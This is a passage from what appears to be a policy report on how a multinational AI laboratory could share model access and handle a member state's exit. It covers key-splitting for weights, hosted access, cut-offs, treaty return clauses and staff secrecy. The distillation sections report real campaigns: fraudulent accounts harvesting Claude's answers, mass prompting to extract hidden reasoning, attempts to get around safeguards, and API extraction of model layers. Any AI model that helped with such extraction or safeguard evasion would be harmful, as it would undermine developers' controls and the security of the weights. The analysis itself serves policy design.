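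These safeguards would probably hinder researchers more than they slow the computers. Confidential mode switches off the tools that show engineers how a chip spends its time, because those tools could leak secrets. Interpretability researchers often write new programs, and each one would need approval. If six governments reviewed a program one after another, taking a week each, the experiment would wait six weeks. The founders could instead approve a general workspace where scientists can run any program, but that would make it easier for someone to copy out the weights.

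Shared keys can also cause deadlock. Shamir warned that a group can become paralysed if every member has a veto, and recommended setting the threshold so that a large majority can act and a large minority can block. If decryption requires six of the nine founders, any four can block it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, the four that matter most to the chip supply, could do so together. The five English-speaking founders could also block decryption, but would need at least one of the other four to decrypt anything. Either group could use its veto in a dispute unrelated to AI.

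A departure could upset this balance. If Germany left and the threshold stayed at six, the other three chip-supply states could still block decryption. If the founders lowered the threshold to five, the English-speaking states could decrypt the weights by themselves. Two-thirds of eight rounds up to six, so MacAskill's rule would preserve the chip-supply states' veto, but it would also let any three states stop the laboratory's work.

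The United States might object that one share in nine is too little for a state with 52% of the votes, since six other founders could decrypt the weights without it. Shamir's method allows unequal shares. If the United States held four shares and each of the other eight founders held one, with a threshold of eight out of 12, the others could decrypt the weights without it only if all eight agreed. But the United States would then need four partners instead of five to decrypt them, and five of the other founders would have to refuse to block it, instead of four.

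All of this also depends on the chip maker, because the founders can trust an attestation report only if they trust the company whose key signs it. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American. In the case that worries MacAskill most, the government that seized the data centre could order these companies to help, for instance by signing a false report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out that Nvidia's system is proprietary, very complex and hard to inspect, so outsiders would struggle to notice.

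*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how rival states could trust such hardware. The states could examine an existing design, develop a new one together, or use redundant designs. For example, a chip might carry one security processor from an American company and another from a European or Asian one, and run the model only if both agreed, so that a false signature from one company would not be enough. The founders would also have to oversee the factories and track the many chips without these protections, since a state that had extracted the weights could run them on those chips.

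## Hosted model access in place of weight transfer

Only a state with the weights on its territory can seize them. Hosted access lets the other members use the model without receiving its weights, and the laboratory can cut off a departing state within minutes. But that state keeps the outputs it has already obtained, which may include training data for a model of its own. While it remains a member, it also depends on whoever runs the service.

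### From request to answer

When a tax office in a member state wants to summarise a letter, its software sends the text to the joint laboratory's servers with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. The servers check the key and the office's quota, which limits how many tokens it can use in a given time. A filter may check for forbidden requests. The model then writes the summary one token at a time, and another filter may check it. The servers log the exchange and send back the summary, so only a few kilobytes of text cross the border.

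The host can cancel the key, cut the quota or tighten the filters. It also decides which version of the model the office uses and when to retire that version. If the office has had the model fine-tuned on old letters, the host stores the tuned model. The office would lose it when the account closed, though it could use the same letters to tune another one.

The host can learn a great deal about its users from the logs. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows what such records can contain. DeepSeek had allegedly been forwarding some of its customers' requests to Anthropic's Claude models without telling the customers. Among those requests, Anthropic found working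 passwords for a Russian government database and the specifications of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme. Unlike those customers, a ministry that used a joint laboratory's model would know where its questions were going, but the host could still read them.

### Central service or licensed copy

Belfield gives two options for sharing a model. Access to a centrally hosted copy carries less risk of theft and misuse. Sending the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country would be more efficient, give users faster answers and let each operator fine-tune the model for particular uses.

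Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. But a power station needs new fuel every year or two, so its supplier keeps some leverage, while a licensed operator can run the same weights for as long as its computers last.

Several arrangements fall between hosted access and weight transfer. A member could run a national gateway that checks its own users and passes their questions on to the laboratory. The laboratory could also run a data centre on the member's soil with its own staff, or install sealed machines there that the member operates but can't open. Google has offered something like the last arrangement since 2025, selling its Gemini models on machines that customers keep in their own data centres, with or without an internet connection.

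| Form | Where the weights are | Who manages the users | What the others can do when the member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central access | The laboratory's data centres | The laboratory | Close the accounts |
| National gateway | The laboratory's data centres | The member | Close one connection |
| Laboratory-run local site | A data centre on the member's soil | The laboratory | Erase the weights, if the member lets the staff do so |
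| Sealed installation | Sealed machines on the member's soil | The member | Stop renewing the machines' permission to run |
| Licensed national operator | The operator's computers | The operator | End the licence and updates, and ask for deletion |

A sealed installation keeps a member's questions private and works when the network is down, but its security depends on hardware that researchers have already broken into. A gateway keeps the weights out of the member's reach and can hide which official asked what. It also makes misuse harder to trace, because it could strip out most of the metadata attached to requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company used such metadata to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

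### What a cut-off recovers

When the laboratory closes a state's accounts, the state loses access to the model and its new versions, and the computing capacity that served it becomes available to the remaining members. Any government software that calls the model stops working until someone connects it to another model.

Software that the model wrote is ordinary code and keeps running. If scientists used the model to find a promising drug, or a spy agency used it to find a weakness in a rival's network, they keep the discovery. Users also keep their skill at dividing up long jobs and spotting wrong answers, and they can use most of that skill with another model.

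The other members would probably worry most about outputs that help a state build its own AI. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, used Claude to help develop reinforcement learning environments and advance its research on model architecture. A member could ask the joint laboratory's model to write thousands of programming tasks with tests, and keep them all after leaving.

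### Copying abilities from answers

A state can also use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities. Its engineers collect questions and the answers that a strong "teacher" model gives, then train a weaker "student" model on them. For a question *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *yₙ*, they adjust the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁), summed from *t* = 1 to *n*,

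where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. This is the same calculation that developers use in pre-training, with the teacher's answers in place of text from the internet. The student learns more from each answer if it also sees how likely the teacher thought the alternatives were, or the reasoning that led to the answer. Hosts therefore often hide both.

A student model may not need many examples. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues took a public model with 32 billion weights and trained it on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on 30 competition maths problems rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they made it generate more reasoning before answering.

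DeepSeek got a similar result that year by distilling its own R1 model. It trained a public model of the same size on about 800,000 examples, most of them showing R1's reasoning, and the resulting model scored 73% on those maths problems. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of that size with large-scale reinforcement learning, the model scored only 47%.

Both students were already capable models, and competition maths suits this kind of training because the answers are easy to check. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks missing from their training data. Anthropic reports that its students improved in fields that hardly appeared in the data, including dangerous fields, but gives no figures. The results may differ because newer teachers write out their reasoning, which a student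 can apply to other subjects.

### The campaigns against Claude

Most of the detailed evidence on unauthorised distillation comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in which a user sends a request and gets an answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. In September Anthropic published figures for five companies:

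| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

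Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that the letter cited 28.8 million exchanges from 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the figures can't be added together.

The companies allegedly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and working through long tasks. Some also had Claude grade other models' answers or clean up training data. Anthropic says the transcripts helped to train three generations of Qwen, but does not say how much they improved the models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restricting chip exports to China. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese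 AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

If Anthropic is right, the open-weight lag of three to seven months already includes the benefit of distillation on this scale, since several of these companies publish their weights. Distillation has kept them close to the frontier, but they have not reached it. A departing state could download one of their models, so distilling the joint laboratory's model might gain it only a few months, unless the regime had held back the laboratory's competitors.

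### Which defences worked

Banning accounts did little by itself. Proxy services, which resell access to Claude, replaced banned accounts with new ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. When Anthropic banned one large group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

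Hiding the model's reasoning helped only partly. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Claude refused most of them, but the company then used the ones that worked on a larger scale. Moonshot and DeepSeek also found a way to recover hidden reasoning. Anthropic has since added further protections, and it is too early to know how well they work.

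Stronger filters worked better in at least one case. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but eventually gave up. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic had also seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected customers. Restricting access probably works best, but an AI regime exists to give its members access.

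Researchers have tried to make a hosted model's answers less useful for training other models. In 2025, Yash Savani and colleagues altered a model's choice of tokens so that other models learned much less from its reasoning, but this also lowered the model's own accuracy somewhat. Hosts also have to watch for leaks of the weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models by sending queries through the API, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder.

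Knowing who its members were wouldn't help a joint laboratory much if a member government decided to distil the model. If a million people in the country each sent ten requests a day, they would make 10 million exchanges daily, compared with an average of about 1.6 million in Alibaba's campaign. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its student models would amount to less than two hours of that traffic. The government wouldn't need fake accounts, because it could save the answers that its own ministries received. The laboratory could forbid members to train models on its answers, but a state that had left would have little reason to obey.

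### Governments that lost access

A member becomes dependent on the others if they can withdraw a benefit it receives. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. They add that a state with geopolitical aims may see this as an advantage. The same risk exists in an AI regime, because members that can cut off a state for leaving can also threaten to cut it off for disagreeing.

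A state could end up worse off than if it had never joined. Suppose its own AI programme would be worth 6 units a year, and it closes the programme in return for hosted access worth 10. It gains 4 units a year while it is a member. If the host then cuts it off and it needs two years to rebuild, it loses the 12 units its own programme would have been worth in that time. It would need three years of membership before the cutoff to break even.

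Commercial providers already decide which countries to serve. Dennis and colleagues noted in 2025 that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most of the world. But Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it lists Russia and Iran as unsupported. OpenAI's list of supported countries omits all three.

Governments and public bodies also lost hosted services in 2025:

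- In March, the United States suspended Ukraine's accounts on a government system that supplies commercial satellite images. It did so during a dispute over peace talks with Russia and restored them within days.
- In May, the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European product.
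- In September, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to *The Guardian*, the unit had moved its store of recorded phone calls elsewhere weeks earlier.

In the Israeli case, the customer lost the service but kept the data. A state leaving an AI regime would similarly keep the model's answers it had saved.

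The clearest case for frontier AI came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order gave no details, but the company believed that officials were worried about a way round Fable's safeguards. The ban also covered citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

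The government withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned the next day with nationality checks, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, according to SC Media UK. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners.

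The practical harm was probably modest, because both models were only days old and Anthropic's older ones still worked. But the order showed that an American ally could lose access to the best models overnight, without any say. Anthropic later reportedly did not give Britain's AI Security Institute Mythos 5.1 for testing, although the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a *Financial Times* report that British officials saw this as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

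### Guaranteeing the service

A contract with Anthropic would not have protected anyone in June, because the company had to obey its government. A University of Surrey paper on the episode recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other. An AI regime's treaty could include such guarantees, but its security exception would need to be narrow. The main treaty on trade in goods lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2019 that judges can review such claims, but the United States rejects that view. A host state with an exception that broad could have issued the June order without admitting a breach.

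The treaty should guarantee members both a set amount of use and a recent model. For example, it might entitle each member to enough tokens for its hospitals and tax offices, from a model no more than six months behind the laboratory's best. If the treaty guaranteed only the amount, the host could meet its obligation with an obsolete model.

Notice before a cut-off would give a member time to move its hospitals to another model, but also time to collect the current model's answers. At 10 million a day, a state with 90 days' notice could save 900 million exchanges, about six times Alibaba's total. The laboratory could limit the damage by withholding newer models from the state during the notice period.

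Members might accept an exception for emergencies, such as the discovery that a model helps people make biological weapons. The treaty could require the host to suspend access for its own users too. In June, American customers lost access to the models along with everyone else, which probably increased the pressure on the government to back down. The laboratory should otherwise keep each state's accounts separate, so that it can cut off one member without interrupting service to the rest.

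An independent tribunal could decide whether a cut-off was justified, but it would have to act fast. Legion, a legal AI company whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later. International courts often take years, though the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea can decide in about a month whether a state must release a detained foreign ship. Even a ruling within a month would have come too late for Legion. The treaty could instead require the host to keep providing the minimum service until the tribunal ruled, except in an emergency.

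If the host ignored the ruling, members would need another source of model access. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states that can't buy reactor fuel because of a political dispute or some other exceptional disruption. The reserve holds about 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fuel one large reactor. An AI regime could keep a copy of a recent model and some chips in a neutral country. The 360 chips that might serve a million people in busy hours would cost about $12 million at early-2025 prices, excluding servers and electricity. The joint laboratory would have to own the chips, because the United States could order an American company to stop serving foreigners wherever its chips are. Keeping a copy there would also create one more place from which someone could steal the weights.

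Holding an older model at home is probably the most reliable protection against a cut-off from the hosted model, since it doesn't depend on a tribunal or another government. A member could download a public model a few months behind the frontier and regularly send it a small share of real work, to check that the member's software still runs without the hosted model. Such a member would also lose less by leaving, which is a disadvantage for the regime. The members might accept that, because a state that can survive a cut-off has less reason to fear joining.

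### Research without the weights

Much serious research requires only the ability to query a model. Britain's AI Security Institute measured the hacking skills of closed American models without owning them. Scientists can use a hosted model to write code or analyse data, and researchers can study how users behave and how well AI agents complete long tasks. If the API allows fine-tuning, they can also test how easily further training changes a model.

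Interpretability researchers need to see inside the model. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit also requires more than asking the model questions and reading its answers. An auditor who can see inside a model can search for failures more efficiently and may find out why it fails.

Researchers can do some of this work remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models for outside researchers, who send short programs that read or change a model's internal calculations and get the results back without downloading the weights. A joint laboratory could offer the same service for its own models if it limited how much data each program could return. Research on pre-training would still have to be done at the laboratory, or on smaller models that members were allowed to keep.

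Research done on a hosted model is also hard to repeat after the host retires the model. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end access to its Codex programming models in three days. About 100 research papers had used them, and after complaints OpenAI agreed to keep them available to researchers. A joint laboratory could promise to keep each version running for several years and let outside scientists check published results on it. Scientists in former member states could still verify old findings if the promise covered them too, but the laboratory would have to limit their use so that they couldn't distil the model.

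## Return clauses and state duties that survive withdrawal

Once a state has left an AI regime, the other members can no longer withhold the files and knowledge it took home, so they can only hold it to duties that outlast its membership. The founding treaty has to create those duties, because most of a member's promises end by default when it leaves.

### The default rule

Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980) sets the default rule. A state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty, but it keeps any right, obligation or legal situation that carrying out the treaty had already created. The state remains fully bound until its withdrawal takes effect, including during the notice period.

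Suppose a joint laboratory gives a member its training methods in 2028 and the member leaves in 2030. The member can keep using the methods because it received them lawfully. If the treaty banned members from using joint research for weapons, that ban probably ends for the member too, because a state that leaves no longer has to perform the treaty. The state still owes any unpaid dues from 2029 and remains responsible for earlier breaches, such as secretly copying weights from a licensed site. The default rule therefore gives the other members no claim against a state that waits to receive its share lawfully and then leaves, although they would have one if it had stolen the material.

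Article 70 applies only if the treaty doesn't provide otherwise, so negotiators can add a survival clause listing the duties that continue after exit. The clause should cover expulsion as well as withdrawal. The treaty also needs its own rules on expulsion, because under Article 60 the other members can end a treaty with a member in serious breach only if they all agree.

It also needs a quick way to settle disputes. Under the convention's procedure, a state that relies on the general rules to leave must normally give the others at least three months to object. If the dispute is still open a year after an objection, either side can take it to a conciliation commission, which has another year to report. The commission's recommendations are not binding, and the model in dispute would be long out of date by the time it reported.

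### What nuclear suppliers can ask for back

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully and called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept running the reactor until 2010. India also built power reactors to a Canadian design near Madras and kept inspectors out of them.

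The US Congress responded with a stricter law in 1978. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists the nine conditions that American agreements with states without nuclear weapons must now normally meet. One is a right of return, which lets the United States demand the material and equipment it supplied, plus any plutonium or enriched uranium made with them, if the state explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the inspections, accounts and seals that the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state that only ends its cooperation agreement with the United States can keep its reactor.

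Under the law's text in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, however, the safeguards last as long as the state controls the material or equipment, even if the agreement ends "for any reason". This is good wording for an AI treaty to borrow because the duty depends on what the state holds, not on whether it is still a member.

The right of return covers objects but not knowledge, although another condition covers some uses of knowledge. If a state builds a plant with "sensitive nuclear technology" from the United States, the plant and the nuclear material it produces fall under all the same conditions. To apply them, the United States would first have to show that the state had used American technology, and moving an enrichment plant to the United States would be impractical.

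The United States appears never to have enforced its right of return. Its 2007 agreement with India also makes the right expensive to use, because a side that wants its equipment back must pay fair market value. Nuclear material has been recovered in other ways. Russia and the United States have each taken back highly enriched uranium from foreign research reactors with the holders' consent. The IAEA removed Iraq's highly enriched uranium by early 1994, under terms the Security Council imposed after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

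### Copies of a plant

In guidelines published in 1978, the main nuclear exporters tried to deal with copying. A state that bought an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or the technology for one, had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built during an agreed period. Plants counted as the same type if they used the same or similar physical or chemical processes, so the supplier didn't have to prove that anyone had copied its drawings.

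The guidelines defined technology as technical data in physical form and left out public information, so an engineer's memory did not count. But once the supplier had sold a plant or its drawings, the presumption would also cover a second plant that the engineer built from memory. The presumption would not have covered India's reactors near Madras, because power reactors weren't among the three types of plant it covered.

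France's 1976 deal to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan had already included a similar presumption, which lasted 20 years. France pulled out in 1978, after its engineers had handed over most of the plans, and Pakistan continued without it. Outside analysts concluded from satellite images that Pakistan probably finished the plant in the 2010s, apparently without IAEA safeguards. Pakistan could argue that its duties ended when France abandoned the contract. An AI treaty should therefore state whether a former member's duties continue if the laboratory stops supplying it.

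### North Korea and Taiwan

North Korea gave three months' notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003, just after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it would leave the next day because only one day of notice remained. Its safeguards agreement was to last as long as its treaty membership, so in North Korea's view it had no duties left.

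A right of return would not have helped, because North Korea had built its plutonium reactor itself from a published British design. Even undisputed foreign property was hard to recover. An international consortium had been building two power reactors in North Korea under a 1994 deal, and when its last workers left in January 2006, the government refused to let them take their vehicles and heavy equipment.

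The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. In 2009 it demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty and its safeguards, as the Nautilus Institute's *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874* shows. North Korea did neither and tested four more bombs by 2017.

The council then tried to make it harder for other states to withdraw. Resolution 1887, of September 2009, affirmed the default rule that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*, the council also urged suppliers to demand a right to the return of exported items, and safeguards on those items that would outlast the buyer's agreements with the IAEA. The White House presented these provisions as a deterrent to withdrawal. But because the council only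 urged suppliers to act, a buyer has the return and safeguards duties only if its supplier writes them into the contract.

| Device | Objects it covers | Does it cover copies and know-how? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US right of return | Supplied material and equipment, and nuclear material made with them | Plants built with sensitive American technology, but not the knowledge itself | No known use |
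| Continuing safeguards under US law | The same | The same | They depend on the holder admitting inspectors |
| 1978 supplier guidelines | Supplied enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants | Later plants of the same type, for an agreed period | Pakistan apparently finished its plant without safeguards, despite a similar term |
| Resolution 1887 | Imported items, if the supplier's contract includes the terms | Nuclear material made with imported technology, but not the knowledge itself | Too late for North Korea |

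Taiwan is a more encouraging case. The IAEA stopped recognising its government in 1971, but inspections have continued under an agreement between Taiwan, the agency and the United States. Taiwan relied on the United States for security and nuclear fuel, so it had good reason to keep admitting inspectors and much more to lose than North Korea if it refused. A former member of an AI regime would probably also keep its promises as long as it still wanted something from the remaining members.

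### What ITER and the European Space Agency let a leaver keep

Civil science projects have much gentler exit terms. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, built by China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Under its 2006 agreement, no member could give notice of withdrawal in the first ten years, and the European side, as host, can't leave at all. A member that leaves must still pay its share of the construction costs and, if the reactor is already operating, help pay to dismantle it.

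The members license their inventions to each other free of charge for publicly funded fusion research. Those licences survive withdrawal, so a former member and the remaining members can keep using each other's inventions for that research.

The European Space Agency's convention also requires a departing state to pay its share of the spending the agency has already committed, and to compensate the agency for any property it loses on that state's territory. The state keeps the rights it has acquired by its exit date.

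So both treaties make a departing state pay but let it keep the knowledge. This makes sense for fusion and space science, where a former member is mostly a competitor and might come back. The United States left ITER's design phase in the late 1990s and rejoined the project in 2003. Permanent licences also encourage members to share their best inventions, because they know they will keep access to everyone else's. An AI regime that copied these terms would give every departing state a lasting right to use the joint methods, and perhaps the weights. If the founders don't want that, they should license the laboratory's work to members only for as long as they belong.

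### Article XV

The draft superintelligence treaty has by far the toughest exit terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that these terms go beyond what its drafters could readily find in earlier treaties.

Under Article XV, a state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During its notice period, it must help the other states certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must also transfer its "covered chip clusters" and "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) to approved recipients abroad, or make them permanently inoperable under supervision.

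A cluster is covered if it has more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips. A departing state could therefore keep 16 H100s in one place, unless the certifiers objected. Those chips could run Mistral Large 4 and, by the drafters' figures, train a model up to the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years.

The treaty doesn't define "ASI-enabling assets", and its only example is equipment for making advanced chips. Model weights would fit a broad reading of the phrase. But the duty to remove an asset or make it inoperable suits a machine better than a file, because a state can send a file abroad and keep a copy. The drafters also accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that developers have already released, so they try only to prevent large amounts of further training. Article XV would probably restrict the use of weights indirectly, by taking away the chips needed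 to run the biggest models.

The treaty does even less about methods and people after a state withdraws. The research bans in Article VIII and the monitoring of researchers in Article IX apply only to parties, and Article XV doesn't extend either to a state that has left. That state could let its scientists resume the banned research, though they would have few chips to test their ideas on.

The remaining parties would then have to rely on threats. Article XII lets them take "Protective Actions" against any state, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The drafters appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many international lawyers would reject a strike against a danger that isn't imminent.

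The procedure also has a gap. The treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve where a withdrawing state's chips go, and it acts only by consensus. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it would still be on the council during its notice period and could veto every proposed destination. In the version of Article XV on the website If Anyone Builds It, the international agency gives this approval instead.

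The larger problem is that a state leaving to build more powerful AI would have to surrender the machines it needed to build it. It would probably keep them and risk the consequences. The drafters concede that sanctions didn't stop North Korea, and suggest stronger options, such as chips that need regular approval from several states, or data centres located in third countries, which could confiscate them. They also restrict what members can build up before they leave. One member can transfer chipmaking equipment to another only if the Executive Council agrees, after considering the risk that the recipient will withdraw. Restricting transfers seems more promising than asking for the equipment back later.

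### Clauses for an AI treaty

A deletion clause might read: "Within 30 days of leaving, the state deletes all unpublished weights, code and data from the laboratory, lists every machine that held them, and lets inspectors check those machines." Inspectors could use the laboratory's transfer records to see which files to ask about. They could confirm that the listed machines were empty, but they could not rule out other copies.

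The clause would still be useful, because without it a former member may lawfully keep what it received. If a whistleblower later revealed a copy, the remaining members would have proof of a breach. Most governments could probably accept deleting files they had only stored. They would be more reluctant to delete a model that a health ministry had fine-tuned on its own records and used every day. The treaty could let them keep weights more than a year old, because public models would usually have matched them by then.

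A clause about derived models could borrow the presumption from the 1978 guidelines. The nuclear exporters could base theirs on the type of process a plant used, but nearly all leading language models are Transformers, so a presumption based on architecture would cover almost all of them. Performance would be a better test: "For two years after the state leaves, any new model trained there that performs as well as the laboratory's models counts as derived from them, unless the developer's records show otherwise." The remaining members could keep derived models out of their markets.

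Provenance tests can often identify a fine-tuned copy if outsiders can query it, but they won't show that someone trained a new model with the laboratory's methods. The presumption helps in the second case because the developer has to produce its code, data and saved checkpoints. But if public models are only a few months behind the laboratory's, a former member could reach the same performance by starting from one of them. The presumption would therefore be most convincing if the regime had held back its competitors.

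The clause could also put off the states with the most to contribute. France might worry that Mistral's next model would count as the laboratory's property if France left. France might accept the clause if companies could register their existing models and methods when their country joined. Companies would also want inspectors to read their records on site without taking copies.

Compliance is easier to verify when a clause requires continued inspection, such as "For five years after leaving, the state admits inspectors to every data centre above an agreed size." The superintelligence treaty's drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Inspectors could therefore catch a former member training a frontier model, but probably not one running a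 copied model on 16 chips.

This clause would probably deter more states from joining than the others would. Finke argues that states will want a credible way to leave an AI agreement because their views of the technology's risks and benefits may change quickly, and a state that must admit foreign inspectors for five more years has only partly left. A state might accept the clause if every member already accepted the same inspections and the duty ended on a fixed date.

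The easiest clause for states to accept would be a promise not to pass unpublished joint work to other states or companies. An honest state would lose little by agreeing, since it would rarely want to help its rivals after leaving. American nuclear agreements contain a similar promise. Inspectors couldn't check compliance directly, but hidden marks in documents might identify the source of a leak.

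None of these clauses has much force if the former member has nothing left to lose. The laboratory could therefore keep part of each member's investment as a deposit, and repay it over several years if the state complied. Suppose a forbidden copy is worth *V* to the state and the others have a probability *q* of discovering it. A deposit of *D* deters the state, if money is all it cares about, when

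*qD* > *V*.

If the chance of discovery is one in five, the deposit must be more than five times the value of the copy. A copy that saved the state a $1.1 billion training run would require a deposit of over $5.5 billion, which few governments would pay. If the laboratory shared only weights that public models had nearly matched, the copy would be worth far less and a modest deposit might be enough.

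## Confidentiality duties of international staff after service

When a state leaves an AI regime, most of its promises end. But its scientists would have signed personal promises to keep the joint laboratory's secrets, and those would normally continue. International organisations have required such promises from their staff for decades, usually with no time limit, and have found them hard to enforce.

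### Five sets of rules

The UN Staff Regulations forbid staff to give governments or other outsiders non-public information they know through their position, unless their work requires it or the Secretary-General agrees. This duty continues after they leave. The IAEA has nearly the same rule, and its statute also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. The Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, also requires the agency to have a confidentiality regime that covers staff contracts and procedures for breaches.

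The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states obey the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, staff sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the next five years. The OPCW treats the duty of confidentiality as lasting longer. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes the agreements as continuing after staff leave and gives no end date. The report describes the OPCW's code of conduct, which requires "utmost discretion", in the same way. A former inspector who disclosed confidential information in the sixth year after leaving might therefore break the code without breaking the treaty's minimum terms.

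Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union protects professional secrets, especially information about companies. Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty, which covers nuclear cooperation, protects classified information. It also binds more people, because a contractor or visiting scientist who learns a secret through dealings with Euratom or one of its joint undertakings has the same duty as an official.

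| Rule | Who must keep the secret | What it covers | Time after service |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Staff Regulations | Staff | Non-public information known through the job | No limit |
| IAEA statute and staff rules | Staff | The same, including industrial secrets | No limit |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW staff | Confidential information from the job | Five years under the annex, no stated limit under the code of conduct |
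| Article 339, EU treaty | Members of institutions and committees, officials, other staff | Professional secrets, especially about companies | No limit |
| Article 194, Euratom Treaty | The same people, plus outsiders whose dealings with Euratom give them access | Classified information | No limit |

Article 194 also has the strongest enforcement clause. Each member state must treat a breach as an offence against its own secrecy laws and prosecute an offender within its jurisdiction if the Commission or another member state concerned requests it.

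A five-year duty of confidentiality would be long enough for most AI methods. With methods improving threefold a year, a five-year-old method needs 243 times as much compute as the latest one for the same result. But a way to make a model help with biological weapons could stay dangerous for decades, so secrets like that need a duty with no end date.

### From suspicion to sanction

Suppose a joint laboratory suspects that a former engineer has given her government an unpublished training method. Its director would first appoint investigators to read access logs and emails and interview her colleagues. The laboratory can discipline current staff who refuse to cooperate, but it can do little more than invite a former employee to an interview.

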